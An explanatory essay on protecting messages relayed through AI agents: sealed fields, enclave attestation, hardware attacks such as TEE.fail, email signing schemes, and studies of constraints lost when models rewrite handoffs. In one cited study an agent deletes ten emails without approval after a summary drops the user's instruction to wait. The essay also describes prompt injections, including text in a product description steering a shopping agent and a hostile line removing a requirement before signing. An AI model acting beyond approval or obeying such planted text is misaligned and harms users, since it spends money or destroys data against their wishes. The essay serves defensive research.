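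Padding doesn't hide who is writing to whom, and a relay needs the next address to forward a message. If a broker carries a message to a furniture supplier and another to a payment tool a minute later, its operator can guess that someone has bought furniture. Nested envelopes, like the one Alice sends through Carl in Hardman's example, can limit the routing information each relay sees to the next address, but a company that runs all the relays can still reconstruct the route.

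### The chair order, field by field

The tasks of the orchestrator, the model router and the translating agent determine what each may do with the four parts of the chair order.

| Part of the order | Relays that may read it | Relays that may write it | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| £6,000 cap | Orchestrator | None | The orchestrator plans within the budget, but the payment tool must enforce the buyer's own figure |
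| Delivery address | None | None | Only the supplier delivers anything |
| Payment token | None | None | Only the payment tool makes the charge |
| Free text | Orchestrator, translating agent | Translating agent | The orchestrator decides what help the order needs, and the translator has to rewrite the text |

The model router may read none of the four. It needs only the next address and perhaps a model's name. With the other fields sealed, the translating agent receives something like this:

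```
order:    7731
language: German
cap:      [sealed: orchestrator, supplier, payment tool]
address:  [sealed: supplier]
token:    [sealed: payment tool]
text:     "Chairs must stack and must not scratch a
           wooden floor. Door code: {A}."
{A}:      [sealed: supplier]
```

The buyer's agent has replaced the door code with a placeholder, {A}. The translator copies {A} into the German sentence, and the supplier's agent decrypts the code and puts it back. This works well for codes, names and telephone numbers, whose meaning the translator doesn't need. It depends on the buyer's agent noticing the door code and on the translator keeping the placeholder. The supplier's software can check that the placeholder is still there.

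Separate fields also create a risk. A relay that handles many orders could move the sealed address from one to another, and each field would still decrypt. The buyer's agent should bind the order number to every sealed field, so that a field from order 7731 fails to decrypt in any other order. It should also sign the sealed fields together with the number, because encryption to a public key doesn't show who wrote them.

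The translator needs to see only the free text. The buyer can shorten it by moving more of the request into fixed fields that the supplier's software already understands, such as a quantity of 40 and a "stackable" box. If everything fits into such fields, nobody has to translate anything. The translating agent can read whatever free text remains, and if it uses a hosted model, so can the company that runs the model and any router in between. The buyer loses little if these companies learn that the chairs must stack. But if the message were a patient's letter to a foreign doctor, the free text would contain the sensitive information, and encrypting the other fields would protect almost nothing important.

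## Whether a relay can process content that its operator cannot see

Even with every other field sealed, the translating agent in the chair order has to read the free text, and the company that runs the agent can read it too. Running the translating software in an enclave could keep the company from reading it. An enclave is a hardware-isolated area of a computer that the machine's owner should be unable to read or change, even with full control of the operating system. The software would decrypt the order inside the enclave, translate it, and encrypt the result before it left. Homomorphic encryption, which computes on data without decrypting it, has the same aim but is far too slow for translation. Software in an enclave works on plaintext, so it avoids most of that slowdown.

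### How a sender checks an enclave

Enclaves divide responsibility between the company that runs a chip and the company that secures it, usually the chip's maker, as Schneier explains in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). The processor encrypts the enclave's memory and keeps the rest of the machine out. But the buyer can't tell from a distance whether the translator really runs in an enclave, or which program the enclave contains. Attestation is meant to answer both questions:

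1. When the enclave starts, the platform computes a measurement, which is a hash of the software loaded into it.
2. The buyer's agent connects and sends a nonce, a random number that it uses only once.
3. The hardware signs an attestation containing the measurement, the nonce and a hash of the certificate that the enclave uses for this connection.
4. The buyer's agent checks the signature, the nonce and the certificate, and compares the measurement with the one it expects. It sends the order only if everything matches.

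The nonce stops the operator from replaying an old attestation, and the certificate stops it from showing the buyer a genuine enclave's attestation while terminating the TLS connection on an ordinary server.

Attestation identifies a program but doesn't show that the program is trustworthy. A translator written to copy every order to an advertiser would pass all four steps if its measurement matched the one the buyer expected. The buyer therefore also has to know what the measured software does.

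### What AEGIS puts inside the enclave

*The Proxy Knows Too Much* applies this method to a model router. Its June 2026 design, AEGIS, splits a widely used open-source router in two. The part that handles requests and answers runs inside an enclave, where the customer's TLS connection ends. Everything else stays on the operator's ordinary server, including customer accounts, billing, stored provider keys and the choice of provider account.

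| Link | What crosses it | What never crosses it |
|---|---|---|
| Customer to enclave | The request, once the check has succeeded | Plaintext before the check |
| Enclave to operator's server | The customer's router key, labels for the model and session, accounts that have failed | Any of the request's text |
| Operator's server to enclave | The chosen provider and account, the provider key | A network address, or a change to the text |
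| Enclave to provider | The unchanged request, the provider key | The customer's router key |
| Enclave to operator's server, afterwards | Token counts, status and delay | The prompt, the answer or any tool call |

The operator can choose a provider by name but can't supply an address. The enclave looks the name up in a list that is part of the measured software, so an operator who asks for an unlisted destination gets an error. The enclave also checks the provider's certificate before sending anything.

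A small program on the customer's machine checks the attestation and sends the request only if every step passes. Some existing enclave routers instead return a signed receipt with the answer. By then the customer has already sent the plaintext and can't take it back, even if the receipt fails to verify.

The attested connection also protects each piece of a streamed answer as it arrives, so an agent behind AEGIS can act on an early tool call without waiting for a final signature, as it would have to with Guan's AEX. The operator can still cut the connection before the rest of the answer arrives, but AEGIS never presents a shortened answer as complete.

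### From the measurement to the source code

A customer has to connect the measurement to source code that someone has read. AEGIS's operator publishes the source and build instructions, signs them together with the resulting measurement, and records all of this in a public log that only allows additions. The customer reads the code or has someone else read it, builds it, and checks that the measurement matches. The customer's software then pins that measurement and accepts no other. Because the log is public, an operator can't easily give one customer a special version without leaving a trace.

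This is practical only if the code is short. The part of AEGIS that handles plaintext has 851 lines. A broader count that includes some supporting code gives 1,236 lines, compared with 10,434 for the most similar open-source enclave router, which does more of its work inside the enclave.

The researchers tested whether ordinary customers could do such an audit by planting ten faults in the code, each breaking one of the design's rules, and giving it to two coding agents. Claude Code found all ten and Codex found eight. Neither reported a fault in a clean copy. These results are encouraging for a first pass, but the faults were isolated and in a minimal test version, and a dishonest operator would hide faults more carefully.

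Changes to billing or account management don't affect the measurement, so customers need a new audit only when the small core changes. They also have to trust the program on their own machine that checks the measurement. If the router's operator supplied that program, the operator could have written it to accept any measurement.

### Attacks, speed and scope

The researchers ran Liu and colleagues' four attacks (rewriting tool calls, swapping package names, waiting for a trigger and copying secrets) against an ordinary router and against AEGIS. All four succeeded on the ordinary router and failed on AEGIS. This follows from the design, because an operator who holds only ciphertext has no readable content to rewrite or copy. In the more informative tests, the operator misused the controls it still has. For example, when the operator's server gave a different model name from the one in the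 customer's request, the request still reached the provider unchanged.

AEGIS added a median of 5.7 milliseconds to a small request. The same relay code took 3.7 milliseconds outside an enclave, so the protection accounts for about 2 milliseconds. The delay grows with request size, reaching 52 milliseconds for one megabyte and 183 for four megabytes, because the software has to encrypt every byte and copy it across the enclave boundary. Opening a session takes another 12 milliseconds. Model calls in the tests took about a second, so few customers would notice these delays.

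These results hold for one operator that owns all the provider accounts. They also assume that the provider and the model are honest, and that nobody attacks the hardware physically or through side channels, such as timing, that leak information from a running processor. If a web page misleads the model into writing a harmful tool call, AEGIS will deliver that call intact.

### What the operator still learns

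The operator sees who the customer is, which provider answers, how long the request and the answer are, when each piece arrives and how many tokens the provider charged for. It can also use the sizes of the encrypted pieces to reconstruct some of a streamed answer, as an eavesdropper could.

A router's operator is better placed than an eavesdropper to infer answers from encrypted traffic. Every connection passes through its server, and it can send its own questions through its provider accounts to learn how known answers look when encrypted. Padding added by the provider doesn't help, because AEGIS divides the answer into new pieces on the way to the customer. The enclave could add its own padding, and the operator couldn't turn it off because the padding code would be part of the measured software. AEGIS doesn't do this yet, so it is safer to ask for the answer in one block.

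### A translator inside an enclave

AEGIS is a forwarding relay that holds plaintext only because providers expect ordinary requests over TLS. If a provider ran its own enclave, AEGIS could pass on ciphertext without decrypting it. The trade-off comes from relays that must read a message to change it, and an enclave helps those relays less.

When AEGIS's code only copies bytes, proving that the code ran also proves that the bytes arrived unchanged. That is no longer true if the code rewrites anything. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* warns that attestation then shows only that the intermediary's program ran, not that the provider received the customer's exact request or that the customer received the provider's exact answer.

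If the translating agent runs in an enclave, and the measurement includes its model's weights and standing instructions, the supplier could use the attestation to check that the operator hasn't swapped in a cheaper model or added an instruction to favour a sponsor's chairs. The hardware can also sign hashes of the input and the output together, which would show that the German order came from running this program on the buyer's English order.

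None of that shows that the German order means the same thing as the original. The attestation is still valid if the model translates "stackable" as "foldable", or if it reads the hidden sentence in the supplier's catalogue and adds a request for a deposit to its reply, because in both cases the program ran exactly as published. The enclave makes such errors harder to notice, since the operator's staff can no longer come across them in the logs.

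The audit is also weaker. A customer can check 851 lines of code by reading them, but people have to test a model to learn how it will treat an unusual sentence, because nobody can work that out by reading billions of weights. Attestation lets a buyer know that the model handling the order is the one that somebody tested. A hosted model with no attestation could change overnight without the buyer knowing.

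The model also has to run inside an enclave, or the company that hosts it can still read the text. Nvidia's data-centre processors have a confidential mode that extends the enclave to the chips that run the model.

### Services that already work this way

Apple's Private Cloud Compute processes requests from Apple devices on attested servers. Apple publishes the server software and records it in a public log, and the device checks a server's software before sending it a prompt. Barczentewicz argues in *Trustworthy privacy for AI* that Apple could safely open the models on these servers to outside developers, since users already accept similar risks when they give apps access to their data.

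WhatsApp's Private Processing is closer to a translating agent, because it summarises messages. According to Meta (2025), the phone encrypts each request with a temporary key that only the phone and the chosen enclaves hold, and the enclaves store no messages. An enclave may pass work to another after checking it the same way the phone does. A chain of agents could in principle work this way, with each agent checking the next before sending it anything.

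In May 2026 Meta used the same system for Incognito Chat, a text-only mode for talking to its assistant. *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (2026) reports that it runs on AMD processors with SEV-SNP and Nvidia's confidential hardware. Cross-Border Data Forum calls the protection "architectural rather than contractual", meaning it depends on how Meta built the system rather than on a promise not to look at the chats.

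Companies can also rent the hardware. In May 2025 Google announced confidential machines with Nvidia H100 processors, according to Unmitigated Risk's timeline of the field. In October 2026 the Brave browser's assistant began offering encrypted chats with GLM, an open-weight model, on confidential hardware (*Brave Browser AI Leo Gets End-to-end Encrypted Chat*).

An operator that can't read its customers' messages also can't check them for misuse. Some people want this, including Signal's Moxie Marlinspike, who opposes AI surveillance of users and runs Confer, a chatbot whose conversations only the user can read (Constantin, 2026, *Marlinspike says AI safety builds ‘a machinery of mass surveillance’*). An operator that wants to filter messages could run the filter inside the enclave and have it output only a yes or a no. Customers could then read the filter's code to see what it outputs, which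 they can't do with an ordinary filter.

### Flaws that attestation missed

Before Private Processing launched, Meta had the security firm Trail of Bits audit it. The firm's *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 problems, eight of them serious. (TEE, short for "trusted execution environment", is another name for an enclave.) Several of the problems would have let an attacker read messages while the phone's check still succeeded.

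In one case, the enclave loaded a settings file after the hardware had taken the measurement. A dishonest employee could have added a setting that made the system load extra code at start-up, and that code could have sent every message to a secret server. The measurement wouldn't have changed, because it covered only the software present when the hardware computed it.

The measurement also omitted the tables that describe a machine's hardware to its operating system. A hostile host could have listed a fake device in them, and the enclave would have given that device access to its memory.

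The attestation also contained nothing specific to the current connection. An attacker who broke into one enclave once and stole its connection keys could have replayed its attestation from a fake server indefinitely. Meta now includes a random value from the phone, which serves as the nonce. The phone also relied on the enclave's own report of its firmware's security updates, which outdated firmware could have falsified. The phone now checks the firmware version against a certificate signed by AMD.

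Meta fixed 16 of the problems completely before launch and four partly. It chose not to fix the other eight, which were all minor. Trail of Bits concludes that enclaves can support private AI features, but expects other companies to repeat these mistakes. A small company that puts a translating agent in an enclave is unlikely to pay for an audit like this one. Outsiders also still had difficulty rebuilding Meta's software to confirm its measurement, so WhatsApp's users can't yet do everything AEGIS requires of its customers.

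### Attacks on the hardware

Software audits don't help if someone can extract the keys that sign attestations. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix extracted such keys in an attack named TEE.fail. They placed a device between a memory chip and its slot on the motherboard and recorded the encrypted data passing between them. According to SecurityWeek, the device costs less than $1,000 to build from off-the-shelf parts.

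The attack works because Intel's and AMD's memory encryption is deterministic, so the same data written to the same place in memory always looks the same when encrypted. By watching for repeated patterns, the researchers recovered secret keys. In some cases these included attestation keys from fully updated machines that were still trusted (The Hacker News, 2025). Someone with such a key can sign an attestation for a program running outside an enclave. The researchers also used the stolen keys to defeat Nvidia's confidential mode and run unprotected AI work that appeared fully protected.

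Two attacks published a few weeks earlier, Battering RAM and WireTap, also used a device on the memory connection, but they worked only on DDR4, an older type of memory. TEE.fail works on DDR5, which the latest servers use.

The attacker needs physical access to the machine and control of the kernel, the most privileged part of the operating system. According to an account Schneier quotes, the attack takes three minutes. An outside hacker would find it hard to get this access and control, but an enclave is meant to keep out the operator, who already controls the kernel and may own the machine.

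Intel and AMD published advisories, but SC Media reports that neither plans to release mitigations. Neither company had promised complete protection from physical attacks. Intel's *Trusted Execution Environments (TEE)* (2025) says that enclaves can protect against "most software-based attacks and many hardware-based attacks", and Trail of Bits notes that AMD's security model doesn't fully cover advanced physical attacks. Customers who are told only that a company "cannot" read their messages are unlikely to know about these exceptions.

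Some attacks don't require physical access. In February 2025 Google found that AMD's processors used an insecure hash when checking updates to their microcode, the low-level instructions inside the chip. According to Unmitigated Risk, an attacker could load malicious microcode on a machine that was supposed to protect enclaves. Chip makers can usually fix flaws like this with an update, which is why the phone's check on firmware versions matters.

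How much the physical attacks matter depends on who has the machine. Meta runs Private Processing itself. It has added controls on which processors the system accepts, which should stop an outsider from using a key stolen from another machine, but users still have to trust Meta not to attack its own servers. AEGIS runs on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, so the router's operator is only a tenant and can't reach the memory chips. AEGIS's customers have to trust Amazon instead, which both runs the machines and signs the attestations, so Schneier's division between the company that runs the chip and the one that secures it doesn't apply.

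That is still a good exchange for most buyers, because Amazon has far more to lose than an unknown reseller of model access and less interest in an order for chairs.

### The Electronic Frontier Foundation's objection

In *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs* (Portnoy and Klosowski, 2026), the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, objects to treating an enclave on a company's server as a full solution for encrypted messaging. Its argument starts from the mathematical guarantee that end-to-end encryption gives people against the company that carries their messages. The EFF is less concerned about AI features that run entirely on the user's device. It also insists that AI features must not lower the security an encrypted app already has, and that users must have an accessible way to turn those features off.

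*AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix*, a post by dkg about an article dkg wrote for the American Civil Liberties Union, makes a similar criticism. It argues that confidential cloud computing rests on "shaky foundations", especially against an adversary as powerful as Meta, and that anyone who wants AI in a private chat should run it locally.

The hardware attacks support both criticisms. Meta might need only a cheap device and a few minutes with a server to read a message inside its own enclave, whereas to read one encrypted to someone else's key it would have to break the encryption or get into a phone. An enclave on a company's server is therefore not an endpoint in the way that a phone is, even if the company can't normally see inside it.

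But the critics are comparing an enclave with a conversation that nobody else could read. In the chair order, the translator's operator can already read all the free text, so moving the translator into an enclave would replace a promise with a barrier that takes deliberate effort to break.

The critics' preferred remedy also suits companies better than it suits people with phones. A hospital that sends patients' letters to foreign doctors could run an open-weight translation model on its own servers. No outside company would then see the letters, and the hospital would not need an enclave. It would still have to check whether the translations were accurate.

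## Whether a rewritten message can be checked against the original

The buyer's agent signed an order in English, but the chair supplier receives it in German and can't tell whether the translation is accurate.

### What the buyer's signature proves about the German order

Call the buyer's order m, the buyer's signature on it s, and the buyer's public key pk. The translating agent applies some function f and delivers

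m' = f(m)

A signature on m verifies m and nothing else:

Verify(pk, m, s) = accept
Verify(pk, m', s) = reject

The rejection is the same for a faithful translation as for a forgery.

Any further checks the supplier can make depend on f. If f is a fixed calculation, such as converting pounds to euros at a stated rate, a supplier who also has m can repeat it and compare the results. If f is reversible, as when a relay adds a footer, the supplier can remove the footer and check the signature on what remains. A language model's translation fits neither case. Many German texts would be acceptable, and the supplier can't reconstruct the buyer's exact English from any of them. Even with both texts and a valid signature on each, the supplier knows only that the buyer wrote m and the translator wrote m', and still has to judge whether they mean the same thing.

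### How email handles edited messages

Some email relays have edited messages for decades. Under DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), the sender's domain signs the body and selected header fields of each message and publishes its public key. If a mailing list then adds a tag to the subject line or a footer to the body, the signature fails. *Reclassifying ARC as Historic* (Adams and Levine, 2026) explains that under a policy system called DMARC, receivers may treat a message as suspect if DKIM fails and the message comes from a server that the author's domain hasn't listed. Mail from a list often fails both tests, so a legitimate message can look forged.

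The IETF published a possible remedy as an experiment in July 2019. *The Authenticated Received Chain (ARC) Protocol* (Andersen, Long and colleagues, 2019) describes an authenticated "chain of custody" in which each handler can record whether the message passed its checks on arrival. The mailing list's server notes that the author's signature was valid, adds the footer, and signs both its note and the new version. A later server can read the notes and verify that nobody has altered them.

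But ARC doesn't record what a handler changed. A dishonest mailing list could replace the whole body and truthfully report that the original had a valid signature. Receivers therefore needed to know which handlers to trust, and Adams and Levine report that nobody managed to build a reputation system for this in ten years. Some receivers kept lists of approved handlers instead, which worked between organisations that knew each other but not across the open internet. ARC was also useful inside single companies, which already trusted their own servers.

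A proposal to reclassify ARC as "Historic" also discourages new deployments. The IETF made the reclassification a working group's only task, with a target date of November 2026. In July 2026, the IETF's list of the group's documents, *Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting & Conformance (dmarc)*, still classed ARC as Experimental.

The proposed successor to DKIM records the edits themselves. In *DomainKeys Identified Mail Signatures v2 (DKIM2)*, Clayton, Chuang and Gondwana (2026) require a relay that edits a message to attach a "recipe" for undoing the edit. Suppose a list adds "[furniture]" to the subject of a ten-line message and a footer below the text. Its recipe would be:

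```
{"h": {"subject": [{"d": ["Order for 40 chairs"]}]},
 "b": [{"c": [1, 10]}]}
```

The "h" entry restores the old subject, and the "b" entry copies lines 1 to 10 of the body, leaving out the footer. The receiver follows the recipe, hashes the result and compares it with the hashes that the author's server signed. If they match, the receiver knows what the author wrote and what the list added. It can then ignore a harmless footer or reject one that links to a fake bank.

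DKIM2 is still an active working-group draft intended to become a standard. Version 09 is dated 1 November 2026 and expires in May 2027.

A recipe works well for a footer but poorly for a translation, because it would have to contain every line of the English text, which amounts to attaching the original. DKIM2 also lets a relay declare that nobody can reconstruct the earlier body. Clayton and colleagues suggest that a receiver might accept such a declaration from a company it has a contract with, but they require signed header fields to be recoverable in every case. An agent protocol could treat the chair order the same way, requiring the price cap and quantity to be recoverable and trusting a chosen translator with the prose.

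### Four ways to tie a translation to its source

| What the supplier receives with the translation | What the supplier can prove | What it can't prove |
|---|---|---|
| The signed English original | What the buyer wrote | That the German text matches it |
| The translator's signed record of its input and output | Which relay takes responsibility for the change | That the translator understood the input |
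| A signature that allows edits only in marked fields | That the other fields are unchanged | That the edits are correct |
| A signed list of constraints as structured data | That an offer satisfies every constraint on the list | That the list is complete and correct |

The simplest way to let a recipient check a rewritten message is to attach the original. A supplier who receives a message translated from English can show the original to someone who reads English or run a second translation. Attaching the original is less useful when a relay has shortened a long conversation to fit a model's limit, because the full conversation would put the message back over that limit. The relay can instead send a hash of the original and a link to it, so that the recipient downloads it only when in doubt. A relay that removed a patient's name for privacy can't attach the original without revealing the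 name.

A signed record of input and output, known as a provenance record, lets an investigator trace a change through several relays. If relay *i* receives one version of the message and sends the next, it signs

rᵢ = (H(mᵢ₋₁), H(mᵢ))

where H is a hash. The output hash in each record must equal the input hash in the next, so a mismatch reveals an edit that no relay has admitted. If "the chairs must stack" is missing from the final order, the investigator compares the saved versions with the hashes and finds the relay that dropped it. Someone has to have kept those versions, because the hashes alone don't reveal the text. Like an enclave's attestation, the record doesn't show that the translation is right. It would be valid even if the translator had ignored the English order and written something else.

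Several systems already sign steps of this kind. *Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists one that signs each delegation from agent to agent and another, AP2, that signs payment instructions. It also cites an attack on AP2 in which text in a product description steers a shopping agent into buying something its user didn't want, even though every signature in the transaction is valid.

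With a sanitizable signature, the buyer gives the translator permission in advance to edit certain fields. The buyer signs the fixed fields, the names of the editable ones and the translator's public key. The translator signs whatever it puts in the editable fields, and the supplier checks both signatures. DKIM2 has a cruder version, in which the signature skips certain header fields that servers often add or remove in transit, so anyone may change those.

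An editable field can still contradict a fixed one. The £6,000 cap may arrive unchanged beside a German sentence that excludes delivery from it, and a supplier's agent that reads both might act on the sentence.

### Why none of these proves that the meaning survived

Signatures and hashes test whether two pieces of data are identical, but a translation is supposed to differ from the original. To prove a translation correct, the supplier would need an exact rule for deciding which German texts are acceptable for a given English one. Such a rule is easy to write for the quantity, which must be 40, but much harder for "will not scratch a wooden floor". A chair with felt pads might qualify, but perhaps not if the pads wear off in a year.

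If someone can write an exact rule for checking a piece of content, that content fits in a structured field and doesn't need paraphrasing. Only content without such a rule still needs a language model to rewrite it. A second model can compare the rewrite with the original and will often detect a missing sentence, but its judgement may also be wrong.

### What language models lose along a chain

Since no proof is available, it matters how often models lose part of a message. Early experiments were modelled on the game of telephone, in which players whisper a message from one to the next. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) tracked the toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length of texts as models passed them on. Biases too small to notice in one output could grow along the chain and make different texts end up similar. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) used chains of translations and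 found that texts became more distorted as chains grew longer and, in many cases, as more languages or models were added. Less random output and stricter prompts reduced the distortion but didn't eliminate it.

Instructions to be accurate may also make a chain look more reliable than it would be without them. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) reran an experiment in which 15 agents passed on a rumour, each in its own words. The message drifted from the original significantly faster without the instruction to be accurate.

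*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measured the damage from repeated editing. The researchers gave 19 models real documents from 52 fields, such as accounts, recipes and sheet music, and paired each task with its reverse. For example, a model might split a ledger into one file per type of expense, then merge the files back together. A perfect model would return the original ledger, so the researchers could measure errors without an answer key. The table shows how much of the content survived, using a separate measure for each field.

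| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% |
| GPT 4.1 | 88.9% | 62.2% | 49.5% |
| GPT 4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% |

About 80 per cent of the loss came from occasional edits that each lowered the score by at least ten points, often after several nearly perfect edits. A relay that has handled ten orders well may still ruin the eleventh. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest mostly introduced errors into it, which are harder to notice. A recipient can detect a missing item by counting the items in an order, but counting won't reveal a wrong price.

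These were demanding edits of whole documents, with unrelated files included as a distraction, so translating a short order should be safer. Of the 19 models, 17 left Python code almost undamaged. All 19 date from March 2026 or earlier. Current models probably lose less, since OpenAI's improved quickly in the 16 months between GPT 4o and GPT 5.4, as the table shows.

### Why limits disappear before facts

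Losing the conditions attached to a message is more dangerous than losing other content. *Facts Without Rules* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested models on summarising conversations that contained useful facts and limits on their use, such as "for the scheduler only". It scored how well each survived, from 0 (lost) to 1 (preserved word for word). With GPT-5-mini, capping summaries at 25 words cut the score for limits from 0.954 to 0.690, while the score for facts stayed above 0.99. Across three models, between 25 and 39 per cent of the limits disappeared entirely at that length, but none of the facts did. Relabelling the limits as instructions instead of context made no reliable difference.

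The wording of a limit also affected whether the next agent obeyed it. GPT-5-mini revealed the private fact in 35 of 48 cases when told to "use discretion", but in two when directly ordered not to disclose it. A relay that softens an order into advice may therefore do almost as much harm as one that deletes it.

*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of softening. In one of its examples, a reviewing agent finds that a document needs security approval before anyone sends it out. The handoff still mentions the approval but calls it a formality, so the requirement no longer stops the next agent from asking to send the document.

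Across six model configurations, the restriction kept its force every time the reviewer's finding went forward directly. Rewriting often weakened it:

| What the rewriting did | Restriction lost its force | Next agent chose a forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the finding on directly | 0% | 0% |
| Compressed it over several steps | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Left the approval for someone later to sort out | 76.7% | 60.8% |
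| Fitted it into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Compressed it but kept the fields for the restriction | 27.8% | 0% |

The multi-step rows come from simulations in which a single response contained all the steps, so they don't show what separate agents would do. The next agent also had instructions not to treat caveats as obstacles, which made forbidden actions more likely. In tests of further models, GPT-5.4 without extended reasoning weakened only 2.9 per cent of restrictions overall, so the results depend heavily on the model.

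In *Governance at the Boundary*, Li and Wang (2026) used separate agents for a bank's checks of new customers and counted the relevant facts that were lost over two handoffs.

| Arrangement | Qwen2.5-32B | gpt-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| One agent does everything | 0 of 16 lost | 0 of 27 lost |
| Three agents in a line | 9 of 16 lost | 1 of 30 lost |
| Orchestrator with subagents | 22 of 26 lost | 1 of 18 lost |

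The samples are small, but they show both missed risks and false alarms. The bank failed to screen a hidden owner of the company when a summary left that person out, and it escalated an innocent case when a summary omitted evidence that the customer only shared a politician's name.

A single agent can also lose a constraint when it summarises its own history to save space. In an example from *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), a user asks an agent to suggest emails to delete but not to act until told. The agent complies until a summary omits the instruction to wait, then deletes ten emails without approval.

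### Sending the constraints separately

All these failures involve a constraint inside text that a model rewrites. Keeping the constraint outside that text works well when its content is right. Sun and colleagues added four fields to damaged handoffs: the stop order, what was missing, who could supply it and what to do meanwhile. The rate of forbidden actions fell from 85.2 per cent to zero. Telling the next agent to check for authorisation cut the rate to 1.6 per cent but left the handoff damaged for any later agent without that instruction. *Governance Decay* (2026) restores constraints by pinning them outside the text that the agent summarises. It also describes an attacker who gets a genuine constraint deleted by manipulating the summary, which pinning should help to prevent.

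Wang and colleagues attached a list of permitted readers to each fact. With a correct list, neither of their two main models leaked anything in its 48 cases. When the researchers reversed the permissions, GPT-5-mini leaked in 44 of 48 cases, so a structured field gave almost no protection when its content was wrong.

Chen and colleagues added signatures. In their system, an orchestrator's model extracts each requirement from the user's request as an exact quotation and a rule that software can check. For the chairs, this might be "at most £6,000" and the rule *price ≤ 6000*. Ordinary code confirms that each quotation appears in the request, signs the list of requirements and later tests the agents' final decision against every rule. If the decision breaks a rule, the agents get one chance to fix it before the system refuses to act.

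When a relay altered the requirements, agents using Qwen3-8B made a decision that broke the original request in 79.2 per cent of runs with an unsigned list and in none with a signed list. With the signed list, however, the system almost always refused to act, so the relay could still stop the work. The code also caught 78.7 per cent of bad decisions, compared with 59.0 per cent for a language model given the same information.

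The weak point is extraction, which happens before the list is signed. Chen and colleagues added one hostile line to the text the orchestrator read, such as a line withdrawing a requirement. The table shows how often the agents then violated the original request even though the list was signed.

| Model | No attack | One hostile line before signing |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14.6% | 37.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 11.1% | 63.9% |
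| gemma-4-12b | 16.7% | 97.2% |

In every violation under this attack, the list was already wrong when the system signed it. Even without an attacker, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-4-12b did slightly worse with signed lists than with ordinary structured messages, because the code enforced requirements that the model had extracted incorrectly. When the researchers gave Qwen3-8B a correct list, the violations stopped.

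The researchers also tested checks to run before signing, such as looking for words like "must" in the request that no item on the list covers. These checks blocked every violation from the hostile line, but rejected between 11.1 and 45.8 per cent of ordinary requests, depending on the model. Some of the word lists were based on the attacks, so the checks might miss a new one.

### Five relays at 98 per cent

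Lost constraints compound along a chain just as delivery errors do. Suppose each relay keeps a given constraint with probability 0.98, independently of the others. The chance that it survives five relays is

0.98⁵ ≈ 0.90

so about one order in ten arrives without it. If an order has ten such constraints, all ten survive only 36 per cent of the time.

Losses at different relays are unlikely to be independent, partly because some constraints are more fragile than others. Suppose nine constraints in ten are so clear that every relay keeps them, while the tenth is vague and each relay keeps it with probability 0.8. The average is still 0.98 per relay. After five relays, about 93 per cent of all constraints survive, which is more than independence predicts, but only 33 per cent of the vague ones do. Loss also slows in the results from Laban and colleagues. At the rate of its first two edits, GPT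 5.4 would have kept about 56 per cent of the content after 20 edits, but it kept 71.5 per cent. The comparison is rough because their score measures similarity, not the survival of single constraints.

A chain can also do worse than the calculation suggests when its relays' errors are not independent. A relay that turns "must stack" into "should ideally stack" makes it easier for the next one to drop the phrase. Relays that run the same model tend to miss the same things, and a deadline mentioned in the message can affect all of them. In one of Sun and colleagues' tests, a light summary weakened 25 per cent of restrictions. Two independent steps at that rate would weaken 44 per cent, but the two-step handoff weakened all of them. That handoff also used different wording and a different format, so the extra step may not be the only cause.

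Relays copy a signed field without rewriting it, so a model can lose the constraint only during extraction. This helps only if extraction is more reliable than the whole chain of rewrites it replaces. In Chen and colleagues' tests without an attacker, Qwen3-8B extracted the most important requirement correctly 80.9 per cent of the time, which is worse than five relays that each preserve it 98 per cent of the time. A stronger model might do much better, and a buyer who fills in the fixed fields directly needs no extraction.
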